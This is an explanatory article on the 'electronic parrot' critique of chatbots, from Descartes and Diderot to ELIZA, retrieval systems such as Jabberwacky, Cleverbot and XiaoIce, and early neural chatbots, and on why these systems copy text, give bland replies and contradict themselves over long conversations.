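# Chatbots as "electronic parrots": copying, long conversation and understanding

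## What does it mean to call a chatbot a parrot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually by text. The name dates from the 1990s and is short for "chatterbot", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, but the first such program appeared about thirty years earlier. Some chatbots perform a task, such as changing a train booking. Others exist to talk, and *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes these as often having no goal beyond an engaging conversation. Such open-ended conversation has no fixed task or topic, and either side can change the subject. A turn is one contribution by one speaker, so a question and its answer make two turns.

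Critics have long called chatbots parrots, or electronic parrots. They mean that a chatbot repeats what people once wrote, as a parrot repeats sounds, without ever knowing what it is talking about. In their view, it seems fluent for a few turns and then loses track of the conversation. The best-known version is "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a phrase that Emily Bender and three co-authors applied to language models in 2021. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

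Calling a chatbot a parrot combines three complaints, though people usually treat them as one. One can be true of a program without the others being true.

### Descartes's machine and Diderot's parrot

The underlying question is some three centuries older than the computer. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked exactly like human beings and proposed two tests for telling them apart from people. The first was conversation. He granted that a machine might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But it could never vary its words so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", which even the dullest human being can do. The second test was action. A machine might do some things better than people, but it would fail at others in a way that revealed it was a machine.

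Both tests rest on an argument about numbers. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to hold enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life. For conversation, this means that a builder would have to prepare a separate response to everything anybody might say. The argument is a rather good forecast of what goes wrong when all the replies are prepared in advance. It has much less force against a machine that composes its replies by some general procedure, a kind of machine Descartes did not consider.

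A few lines later, Descartes wrote that magpies and parrots can pronounce words as we do, yet cannot speak "so as to show that they understand what they say". People born deaf and unable to speak, on the other hand, invent signs and make themselves understood, so the birds' failure is not due to a lack of vocal organs. He concluded from this that animals have no reason at all, which is much more than the observation supports.

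Denis Diderot used the parrot differently in *Pensées philosophiques*, which he published anonymously in 1746. In the twentieth of its numbered thoughts, a deist asks an atheist whether he is a thinking being, and the atheist asks how anyone could doubt it. The deist answers that he can observe only sounds and movements, and that Descartes saw the same in animals and still denied that they think. For all the deist can tell, other men might be parrots that somebody has trained without his knowledge. The atheist replies that sounds and movements are the wrong evidence. He says one should judge by how ideas connect and whether one statement follows from another, and that if a parrot could answer everything, he would declare it a thinking being without hesitation.

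This last remark now circulates as Diderot's own opinion. The encyclopedia article *Turing test*, for example, presents it as a forerunner of Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's. The article adds that Diderot did not necessarily agree with the remark. That caution is right, because the atheist makes the remark and the deist, whose position was closer to Diderot's at the time, uses it to argue for God. He says that if orderly talk is enough to prove a mind, the wing of a butterfly proves a far greater one.

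Descartes and the atheist both treat conversation as the evidence that counts, but Descartes infers from a failure to reply that there is no reason behind the words, while the atheist infers from success that there is thought. Someone can accept the first inference and reject the second, and a 2026 dispute is about whether to reject the second. James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and found its response so perceptive that he told Claude it was conscious. Gleick writes that Dawkins "appears to have gone a bit mad". Consciousness is a further matter than understanding, but Dawkins, like the atheist, inferred a mind from good replies.

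### Three claims in one word

In *Neural Chitchat* (2021), Barry Smith and Landgrebe make the full case for calling a chatbot a parrot. They criticize XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014 and that its developers called the most popular social chatbot in the world. They argue that XiaoIce copies, because its replies are attempts to reproduce whatever followed similar strings of symbols in its stored dialogues. They also argue that it cannot keep a conversation going, because its replies grow more incoherent as the conversation gets longer, and that it does not understand, because nothing in it interprets what the user has written.

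In their account, the machine merely mimics, so it interprets nothing, and so it cannot follow a dialogue as it develops. That may well be the right explanation of XiaoIce, but it is a claim about how one sort of program works. Mimicking, failing to interpret and failing to follow a dialogue don't logically have to occur together. This is easiest to see in human examples, because there is less argument about what people understand.

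Suppose a man has lost his voice after an operation, and he answers his wife by choosing among four thousand phrases that actors recorded for his tablet. Every word he plays is a copy of something another person said. They still talk all evening, and he understands her perfectly well.

Suppose a woman with severe amnesia has a visitor. She makes up her own sentences and understands each question. After five minutes she has forgotten what they were discussing and asks the visitor, for the third time, where he has come from. She isn't copying and she does understand, but she cannot sustain the conversation.

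At a dinner, finally, a guest finds himself next to an expert on the mathematics of knots. He keeps her talking through four courses by turning whatever she says into another question. His sentences are his own and the conversation never flags, and he has not followed a word about knots. (He does understand English, of course. To say that somebody "does not understand" is incomplete until one adds what it is that they fail to understand.)

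Peter Mawhorter (2026), in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, argues that a person and a parrot can have a genuine conversation about food. When asked whether it wants a cracker, the parrot knows what "cracker" refers to, and its idea of a cracker is close enough to the person's for them to communicate. The same bird might also recite a line of Shakespeare that means nothing to it. On this view, a parrot understands some of its words and merely repeats others, so calling a chatbot a parrot to mean that it only repeats words slightly understates what parrots can do.

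The claims need to be kept separate in practice because each requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether a chatbot copies by comparing its output with its corpus, the body of recorded text that a system searches or is trained on. They can test whether it can sustain a conversation by continuing to talk to it. There is no agreed measure of understanding, and much of the philosophical argument is about whether the results of the other two tests are relevant to it at all.

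### Four kinds of chatbot

The answers also depend on the machine. The oldest chatbots follow rules that a programmer writes by hand. The model for all of them is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in *ELIZA* (1966) in enough detail to show how it works. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of ranked keywords, where a higher-ranked keyword displaces a lower-ranked one. Each keyword has patterns for taking a sentence apart, and each pattern has rules for putting the pieces back together in a new form.

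One of Weizenbaum's patterns is (0 YOU 0 ME). Each zero stands for any number of words, so the pattern fits "It seems that you hate me" and divides it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The response rule for this pattern is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which the 3 means "insert the third part". ELIZA therefore prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so if the user had typed "It seems that you marmalade me", ELIZA would have printed "What makes you think I marmalade you".

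If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark with no content or sometimes uses a reply it made from an earlier sentence and stored. Early in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions that a boyfriend insisted on the visit. Many turns later, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword and retrieved a stored reply, but the result looks like a shrewd connection.

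Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist responds "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the response has some purpose. People typing to ELIZA made the same assumption and credited it with background knowledge and insight, all of which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". ELIZA is an odd sort of parrot because it has no corpus of other people's talk to repeat, only some stock phrases and the user's own last sentence turned around. The case against ELIZA therefore rests on the other two claims.

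Later programmers built on this method. Kenneth Colby and colleagues built PARRY in the early 1970s to imitate a paranoid patient. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains that it had variables for "fear" and "anger" that could change during a conversation. It gave more hostile answers when provoked. Richard Wallace's Alice let people customise their own chatbots, but *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that casual-chat programs like Alice could not keep up a dialogue for long.

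A retrieval chatbot avoids most of the hand-writing by selecting a stored reply, usually one that a person once wrote. *IntelligentWeb Agent for Search Engines* (2013) describes a simple form in which the program scans the input for keywords and returns the reply from a database that shares the most keywords or has the most similar wording. Suppose a user types "I've just moved to Leeds", and the database holds an old conversation in which someone wrote "I've just moved to Lisbon" and someone else answered "Lucky you, how's the weather?" The program returns that answer, which is good English because a person wrote it, and which roughly suits the remark. The charge of copying is true of this kind of system, by design. It remains unclear how long stored replies can keep fitting a new conversation.

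In the mid-2010s researchers began to build generative chatbots, which compose a reply word by word from learned probabilities instead of looking up a finished one in a table. These chatbots used neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that training changes slightly, example by example, until the output is closer to what the examples contain. The available corpora included chat logs, help-desk records and film subtitles, according to *Creativity in Machine Learning* (2016). A typical network of this type turned the user's sentence into a string of numbers, then chose each word of the reply based on those numbers and the words already chosen. Such a program could produce a sentence that appeared nowhere in its corpus, or one that appeared there thousands of times, such as "I don't know", which is one of the bland answers that Smith and Landgrebe complain about.

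Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, typically run on large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The neural chatbots of the 2010s did something similar on a small scale, so the two generations differ less sharply than they appear to. But developers now train far larger networks on books, web pages and computer code as well as dialogue. They then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, where it might otherwise just continue the text. To reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. After "The kettle is", it might give "boiling" a 40% chance and "on" 25%. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next piece.

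A model's context window is the stretch of text, including earlier turns, that it can take into account when it replies. With each new message from the user, the software normally gives the model the preceding conversation as well. Something the user mentioned in the first turn can affect the fiftieth if it still fits inside the window. Once it falls outside, it has no effect on the reply unless the software has kept a note of it and adds that note back in.

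## How does a retrieval chatbot pick its replies, and why does it lose the thread?

A retrieval chatbot answers by searching for a stored reply. Engineers already had good tools from web search, and by the 2010s they had plenty of social media exchanges to search.

Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, built a retrieval chatbot at the Chinese technology company Huawei. They collected 618,104 comments people had written under 38,016 posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and stored each comment with the post it answered.

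### From words to a score

The simplest retrieval chatbot stores pairs, each consisting of a message and the reply somebody gave to it. When a new message arrives, the program turns it into a vector, here a list of how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the message. It compares this list with the list for every stored message, finds the most similar message, and prints the reply that goes with it.

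The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a new message **q** and a stored message **p**, it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|}$$

The top line is each word's count in one message times its count in the other, added up over all the words. The bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Dividing by the lengths stops long messages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The score is 0 if the messages have no word in common and 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions. Word order makes no difference, so "Do you live alone?" and "You do live alone" score 1.

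Suppose the program has only five stored pairs, each with a reply written by a different person. A user types "So do you live alone?" and then "And how old are you?" Each question has five different words, so its vector has length √5. Each stored message has four different words, so its vector has length √4 = 2. The denominator is therefore 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47 in every case, and the numerator is the number of shared words.

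| Stored message | Stored reply | Score for "So do you live alone?" | Score for "And how old are you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you live alone? | No, I live with my wife. | 4 / 4.47 = 0.89 | 1 / 4.47 = 0.22 |
| How old are you? | I'm fourteen. | 1 / 4.47 = 0.22 | 4 / 4.47 = 0.89 |
| Where do you live? | In a village near Bergen. | 3 / 4.47 = 0.67 | 1 / 4.47 = 0.22 |
| Are you a robot? | No, are you? | 1 / 4.47 = 0.22 | 2 / 4.47 = 0.45 |
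| Do you like music? | Mostly jazz. | 2 / 4.47 = 0.45 | 1 / 4.47 = 0.22 |

The program prints "No, I live with my wife" and, one turn later, "I'm fourteen". Each reply is a good answer to its question and scores well above the other candidates, but the program doesn't take the first reply into account when it scores candidates for the second.

Real systems weight the words. A common scheme, which Ji and colleagues used, multiplies each word's count by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of stored texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. All five stored messages contain "you", so its weight is log(5/5) = 0 and it has no effect on the match. Only one contains "old", so its weight is log 5, or about 1.6. Weighting generally improves matches, but here the chatbot still picks the same two replies and the contradiction remains.

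Ji and colleagues also compared the new message with the stored replies themselves, and added up several such measures using weights the program learned from examples. People had labelled 12,402 candidate replies to 422 posts as suitable or unsuitable. With the basic measures, the program's first choice was suitable 57% of the time. Adding three more elaborate measures raised this to 64%. One of these learned which words tend to go together across posts and comments, so a comment on a sunset in Zurich could rank higher as a reply to a post about a sunset near Sicily.

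That is a respectable result for a single reply, which is all they attempted, but it isn't enough to sustain a conversation. If every reply had an independent 64% chance of being suitable, five in a row would be suitable only about one time in ten. Even that estimate is generous, because people who judge replies one at a time can't notice when two conflict.

In one failure they describe, the program answered a post about a course that Professor Wang was going to teach with a comment from somebody who wanted to attend Professor Li's course. Changing the name would have made the comment fit, but the program only selects replies and cannot edit them. Another user wrote that he had checked and that Wang Fengyi was *not* his maternal grandfather. The program chose a comment exclaiming that Wang Fengyi was his maternal grandfather. The post and the comment match closely except for the "not", which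 a program that counts words treats like any other word.

### Training the program to match

Counting shared words has an obvious weakness, since a good reply often has no word in common with the message. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, trained neural networks to judge the fit instead. Their corpus held 930,000 two-person conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with Ubuntu, a free operating system. One network goes through the conversation so far, word by word, and condenses it into a vector *c*. A second network with the same settings condenses a candidate reply into a vector *r*. The program then calculates

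$$p = \sigma(c^{\top} M r + b)$$

*M* is a grid of learned numbers that turns the reply's vector into a prediction of the sort of conversation it belongs to. Multiplying by *c* measures how close that prediction is to the actual conversation. *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, giving an estimated probability that this reply came next. The researchers trained the model on equal numbers of true continuations and random replies from elsewhere in the corpus.

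They tested the programs by mixing the true next reply with nine random ones. Guessing would pick the true reply 10% of the time. Matching by weighted word counts ranked it first 41.0% of the time, and their best network did so 60.4% of the time. A simpler network managed only 40.3%, which they thought was probably because it could not make use of long contexts. Using a neural network was therefore not enough to improve on word matching, and the best network's ability to carry information forward from earlier words seems to have mattered a good deal.

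By 2019 the matching was much better. *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and compared three ways of scoring a reply. A bi-encoder makes one vector for the conversation and one for the reply, and the score is their dot product. The reply's vector doesn't depend on the conversation, so the program can calculate the vectors for all its stored replies in advance and then search 100,000 of them in 22 milliseconds. A cross-encoder processes the conversation and a candidate reply together, so every word in one can affect how the network treats every word in the other. But it has to start afresh for each candidate, and the same search would take nearly four and a half minutes. The paper's own poly-encoder is a compromise that keeps the stored reply vectors but uses several vectors for the conversation.

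On a test with twenty candidate replies, the best bi-encoder picked the true reply 84.8% of the time, the best poly-encoder 86.8% and the best cross-encoder 87.9%. In a separate study in which people compared chatbots on the same task, the poly-encoder beat every rival, including newer generative programs.

Still, the nineteen wrong candidates were random remarks from other conversations. They would rarely include a reply that suits the topic but contradicts what the speaker said four turns earlier, so a program could score very well without being good at avoiding contradictions. The test also guarantees that a right answer is on the list, which no real conversation does.

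### Jabberwacky and Cleverbot

The British programmer Rollo Carpenter let users write his chatbots' corpus, an idea he dates to 1988. His program Jabberwacky went online in 1997 and its successor, Cleverbot, in 2008. According to Jabberwacky's website, quoted in Rettberg (2004), *Jabberwacky*, the program "stores everything everyone has ever said" and has no hard-coded rules. Roughly, the program stores what users type in response to its remarks. If another user later types a remark similar to one of these, the program can reply with the stored response.

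Carpenter described this as a feedback loop that "borrows the users' intelligence". He called Cleverbot a "conversational Wikipedia", according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *Chatbot History*, describe the process as finding a human response to the same statement and repeating it. In their sample conversation, Cleverbot claims to be revising for "Maths history". Two questions later, the user asks what maths history is, and Cleverbot replies that it doesn't know, "farming maybe".

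In October 2008 Jabberwacky competed for the Loebner Prize at the University of Reading. Each judge typed to a hidden program and a hidden person side by side for about five minutes. The university's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) contain twelve of these conversations. The person's replies are a useful comparison because the same judge often asks the program and the person the same thing.

One short stretch works very well. Jabberwacky printed "Tell me a joke", and a judge called James asked what you get when you pour boiling water down a rabbit hole. The program printed "What?" James answered "Hot cross bunnies!!!", and it replied "Ha! Ha! Ha! It's fun." The hidden human, given the same riddle, apologised for not being much of a comedian. A riddle has a fixed form, and the listener's lines are nearly the same every time, so a large log is almost bound to contain suitable ones. They fit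 whether or not anybody gets the joke. James then asked "Fun or funny?", a question about the program's own last remark, and the program asked him whether he had a girlfriend.

Linda's conversation went wrong more gradually. Jabberwacky claimed to be a human from California who made "sortware", a typo presumably made by an earlier user. Linda asked what sort of software, and the program replied, "Soup? Taco ain't a soup". When she asked why it was talking about tacos, it replied, "Because I am looking for him." She asked who, and it replied, "You said you were mikedegenerate!" Each of the last two replies fits the question just before it reasonably well, since a "why" question gets a "because" and a "who" question gets a name. But "him" doesn't fit the earlier talk of tacos, and Linda had given the program her name about four minutes earlier, when it asked.

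Jabberwacky gave another judge, Liz, contradictory answers about itself, almost exactly as in the wife-and-fourteen example. Its replies described it as female, then as "An old thirty man", then as a wealthy banker from Norway who lived in Canada. When Liz asked what a banker does, it printed "I'm not a boy so I don't know." Most of these replies would make sense on their own.

The transcripts also show where Jabberwacky's words came from. It tells several judges that they are computers, or says that it is not a robot, which is what people type to a chatbot. It accused one judge of copying, saying "Your words are nothing but delicious copy-pasta" (copypasta is internet slang for text that people copy and paste). If the website's description is accurate, somebody had once typed that line into the program, and the program was repeating it.

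### XiaoIce's mixture

XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot that Smith and Landgrebe criticized, had many more processing steps around the search. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), the program first rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own. In one conversation about a singer called Ashin, the user typed that he neither liked nor disliked "him", and the program replaced "him" with "Ashin". A few turns later XiaoIce offered to send a song, the user typed "Okay", and the program expanded this to "Okay, send The Time Machine". A search for "Okay" alone would have matched a huge number of unrelated exchanges.

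Three components then propose replies. The first searches the stored pairs and returns up to 400 candidates. The second is a neural network that composes up to 20 new replies word by word. The third searches sentences from public lectures and news reports, which were not replies to anything. It adds related topics to the search so that it doesn't simply repeat the user's words. For a question about Beijing, it might also look for sentences about the Great Wall.

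A ranking program scores all the candidates together, based on how well each one fits the rewritten message and the conversation as a whole, and whether it suits XiaoIce's persona, an eighteen-year-old girl with fixed interests and a sympathetic manner. For candidates from the stored pairs, the score also depends on how closely the old message resembles the new one. XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. If there are none, it uses a line written by an editor, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

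Still, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from records of its own past conversations, so Smith and Landgrebe had good grounds for saying that it copied. Their claim that nothing in it interprets the user's message is harder to reconcile with the rewriting step, although they could answer that replacing one string of symbols with another isn't interpretation.

### Why the conversation comes apart

The program in the worked example looked only at the latest message. Simply adding the earlier turns to the word count makes its replies worse, because words from those turns can outweigh the words in the new question. Suppose we combine the user's two questions and the reply about the wife into one vector. "You" and "live" now count twice, and the vector's length is √20. The stored question "Do you live alone?" scores 6 / (2 × √20) = 0.67, while "How old are you?" scores only 5 / (2 × √20) = 0.56. So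 when the user asks about age, the program repeats that it lives with its wife.

The program needs a way to work out which earlier words still matter. The trained encoders learn to do this from examples, and XiaoIce's rewriting does it for pronouns and unfinished sentences. Better matching helps more with this cause of breakdown than with any other.

It helps less with contradictions. People who talk to each other build up common ground, which is what they take each other to know and accept. Once Liz has heard that the banker lives in Canada, both sides are supposed to treat that as settled. A simple retrieval program may keep every word of the conversation, but it doesn't mark "the banker lives in Canada" as a statement that later replies must not contradict.

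An encoder that takes in the whole conversation can learn that people who mention a wife are rarely fourteen. But it learns which replies usually follow a conversation, and most contradictions involve nothing unusual. A Norwegian banker might live in Chile, so "Chile" is a plausible answer when he is asked where he lives, and it is wrong only because he has already given a different one. To rule out such answers reliably, a system has to record what it has claimed and check each candidate reply against that record. XiaoIce had a fixed profile and a list of the people and things mentioned so far, but these didn't amount to a full record of what it had told the user.

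The stored replies make the problem worse because so many different people wrote them. The thirty-year-old man, the banker and the person who was not a boy may all have been telling the truth about themselves. Each was consistent, but the program mixed their replies in one conversation. Measuring the similarity between a message and a reply can't make replies from different people consistent with each other. A filter can help by removing replies that don't suit the persona, as XiaoIce's did, but this leaves fewer replies to choose from.

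A retrieval chatbot also never has enough stored replies to cover every possible conversation. Suppose there are 100 sensible ways to continue at every turn. This figure is a guess, and probably too high for the reply to "How are you?" After one turn there are 100 possible histories, after two there are 10,000, and after five there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Existor's *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) puts Cleverbot's log at about 3 billion interactions. Even if each interaction supplied a reply to a different five-turn history, the log would lack replies to about 70% of those histories.

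XiaoIce had collected more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018, which is in principle enough to cover every history of five turns. But a sixth turn raises the number of histories to a trillion, and 30 billion is 3% of that. With a seventh, it is 0.03%. Collecting more conversations can't solve the problem, because the log would have to be a hundred times larger to cover each additional turn. Descartes made much the same argument, without numbers, against a machine with a separate arrangement for every occasion.

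The sum is too pessimistic in assuming that each history needs its own reply. "Enjoy your trip!" fits thousands of them, and a program that recognises similar meanings in different words can use each stored reply for more histories. A large log therefore works well for greetings, riddles and popular topics, but the replies that fit the most histories tend to contain the least information. Suppose the user in the worked example had asked the natural next question about the wife, "What is her name?" It shares no words with any of the five stored messages, so every score is 0. A better matcher would find the closest stored message, but it could not produce a name that wasn't in the store.

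XiaoIce's developers admitted that their stored pairs had low coverage, so they added a neural network that composes replies. They had judges rate replies in several thousand conversations. With retrieval alone, 35.0% of the replies got the lowest mark, meaning they were likely to end the conversation. With both retrieval and the neural network, the share fell to 23.1%. The neural network could respond to anything, but when it worked alone, 66.6% of its replies got the lowest mark.

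## Why did early neural chatbots turn bland and contradict themselves?

XiaoIce's neural network worked in much the same way as the other generative chatbots that researchers built between about 2015 and 2021, before much larger language models replaced them. Smith and Landgrebe had these earlier chatbots in mind when they made their argument.

### Learning to predict the reply

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015), who worked at Google, borrowed the sequence-to-sequence network from machine translation. A translation network learns from pairs of sentences, one in each language, but they trained theirs on messages paired with the replies that followed.

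The network goes through the message one word at a time and updates a list of numbers at each step. At the end of the message, this list has to represent all of it. The network then assigns a probability to every word that could begin the reply. During training, the program checks the probability of the word that the person really used and adjusts the network to raise it. It then supplies that word and does the same for the next one. The probability of a whole reply *T* to a message *S* is the product of these steps:

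$$p(T\mid S)=\prod_{k} p(t_k \mid S, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Here *t*ₖ is the *k*th word of the reply. Training adjusts the network to make this product as large as possible across all the recorded replies.

In a real conversation there is no recorded reply, so the program feeds the network's own choices back into it. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search extends several promising partial replies at once and picks the one with the highest overall probability.

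Vinyals and Le trained one network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a reply to the line before, even though the same character often speaks both. The network answered yes when asked whether a cat has a tail, but "three, i think" when asked how many legs a spider has. Most of the questions they published were not in the training text, so it was not simply looking up answers. They also put 200 questions to both the network and Cleverbot and showed the answers to four judges. At least three judges preferred the network on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements.

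Vinyals and Le admitted that training a network to predict the next line does not teach it to exchange information as people do in conversation, usually over many turns.

### Why the most probable reply is dull

Suppose a corpus contains the question "What did you do at the weekend?" 100 times. Ten people replied "I don't know", and the other 90 each gave a different answer, such as "I painted the shed". Training pushes the network's probabilities towards these proportions, so a well-trained network gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each of the other answers 1%. If the program always picks the most probable reply, it will say "I don't know" every time, even though 90% of the people said something else.

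The network has learned the proportions correctly. Its replies are bland because the program always picks the most probable one. If it drew replies at random according to their probabilities, it would say "I don't know" only one time in ten.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found much the same in practice. Their network's top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine", with "Twenty-five" further down the list. In one test, four stock replies made up 32% of the network's output: "I don't know", "Oh my god", a statement that the other speaker made no sense, and a polite way of calling something a bad idea.

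Their correction was to score each reply by

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda \log p(T)$$

where *p(T)* is the probability of the reply when the message is ignored, and λ is a weight that sets how much this counts. If λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of *p(T|S)*/*p(T)*, which is how many times likelier the reply becomes once the message is known.

To rework the example, we need a value of *p(T)* for each reply. In the subtitles that Li and colleagues used, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", so we can use 0.0045 as an approximate value for that reply. For "I painted the shed", we assume a frequency of one line in 100,000, or 0.00001.

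| λ | Score of "I don't know" | Score of "I painted the shed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| 0.25 | −0.95 | −1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3.10 | 6.91 |

When λ is 0, there is no correction and the dull reply, "I don't know", scores higher. It still scores higher at 0.25, but from about 0.38 upwards the remark about the shed does. "I don't know" is 22 times more likely after this question than in general, while the remark about the shed is 1,000 times more likely.

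The correction can also favour nonsense, because ungrammatical sentences are rare too. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by applying it only to the first few words of a reply, which largely determine the rest. In a second version, the ordinary network proposed a long list of replies and another network estimated how well each one predicted the message. "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow almost anything. They used both versions only to choose replies and did not change the training.

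On film dialogue, the first version more than tripled the share of different words in the network's output. "How much time do you have here?" now got "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But "I'm losing my grip" got "I'm the only one in the world", which is less dull than the old reply but hardly more relevant. In a test on Twitter messages, judges preferred the second version to the uncorrected network by a modest margin. Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones, which somewhat favoured the correction.

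*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes a more direct control, which boosted the scores of rare words by an adjustable amount. When a user mentioned studying law, the chatbot originally replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a moderate boost, it also asked how long the user had been studying. With a larger one, it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Replies turned into nonsense at different settings for different messages, so no single setting was right for all of them.

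### Shuffling the conversation

A good reply often depends on more than the last message, but giving a network the earlier turns doesn't guarantee that they affect its output. See and colleagues gave their network the whole conversation so far, and it still tended to produce remarks unrelated to what the user had just written, such as "Do you have any pets?"

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* by altering the conversation history. They trained three small networks on ordinary conversations. Two were recurrent networks, which process text word by word and carry a running summary forward. One of these also had attention, which lets particular earlier words directly affect each new one. The third was a transformer with only two layers, because a larger one overfitted the small datasets. When testing the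 networks, they shuffled, reversed or deleted earlier turns, or scrambled the words within them, and measured how much harder it became for each network to predict the person's actual reply.

Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between at each step. Lower is better, and if the history matters to the network, damaging it should raise the figure a good deal. These are the results on Persona Chat, a set of about 11,000 conversations between people who had each received a short invented profile:

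| | Recurrent | Recurrent with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with the history intact | 43.24 | 42.90 | 40.78 |
| Increase with turns shuffled | 6.29 | 6.70 | 1.22 |
| Increase with turns reversed | 13.11 | 11.61 | 1.41 |
| Increase with only the last turn kept | 3.27 | 4.44 | 1.90 |
| Increase with words shuffled within every turn | 1.29 | 2.03 | 0.01 |

Scrambling the words of every turn barely changed the transformer's predictions, so it was treating each turn more or less as a bag of words. In one of the paper's examples, a recurrent network gave the same reply, "How much is it?", after a shop assistant's greeting was scrambled into "I afternoon help you Good?! Can" and the customer's request for a silk coat was scrambled too.

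The recurrent networks seem to have made more use of the history, since reversing the turns raised their perplexity by more than a quarter. But reversing also puts the oldest turn where the network normally finds the message it has to answer. Removing all but the last turn is a better test of what the earlier turns contributed, and it raised perplexity by 5% to 10%, depending on the network.

The networks could use earlier turns when the replies depended on them. Sankar and colleagues also tested them on conversations in which two people work out which friend they have in common, using facts from earlier turns. Keeping only the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity from about 11 to about 31, and the increase was larger still for the recurrent network with attention. In small talk, the last turn is often enough to predict the next one, so a network gains little in training from learning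 to use the rest. Averaging the score over all words can also hide errors in the few that matter most. If one reply in fifty depends on a name mentioned six turns earlier, a network can get that name wrong every time with little effect on its overall score.

Later researchers tried to make networks more sensitive to the conversation history. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020) repeated the shuffling test with networks that condense each turn separately before combining the turns. It found that improved versions of this design usually reacted more to the shuffling than networks without it. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) proposed a change in training for the same purpose. The 2019 results can't be used to predict how current language models behave. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that these models' later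 answers can improve when a researcher edits one of the model's own earlier turns.

### A lawyer and a doctor

Vinyals and Le's network answered that it was a lawyer when they asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when they next asked "what do you do?" In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When they asked where it lived, it answered Los Angeles, Madrid or England, depending on how they worded the question.

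Early neural chatbots contradicted themselves for a reason similar to that of retrieval chatbots, which print different people's replies in one conversation. A sequence-to-sequence network composes its own replies, but with the usual way of choosing words, each reply is a kind of consensus of everyone who answered something similar. If Los Angeles is the most common answer to one wording of a question and Madrid to another, the network will give both. Each can be the best guess for its wording, but the most common answers to ten questions may not describe any one person. Training does little to prevent this because it scores each recorded reply separately, without measuring whether the network's answers are consistent with each other.

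Li, Galley and colleagues tried to fix this with speaker profiles. They gave each of about 74,000 Twitter users a list of numbers, which the network learned during training and used in choosing every word of a reply. Users who wrote similar replies ended up with similar numbers, so the network could guess where a user lived without being told. If one British-sounding user had mentioned living in the UK, the network became more likely to give that answer for another.

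With one profile, the network consistently answered that it came from England, lived in London and had studied business. With another, it answered that it lived in Jakarta but came from England, and that it had studied both business and psychology. Judges compared the profile network with an ordinary one on pairs of related questions, such as which country and city it lived in. Leaving out ties, they rated the profile network more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers called their gains "not spectacular".

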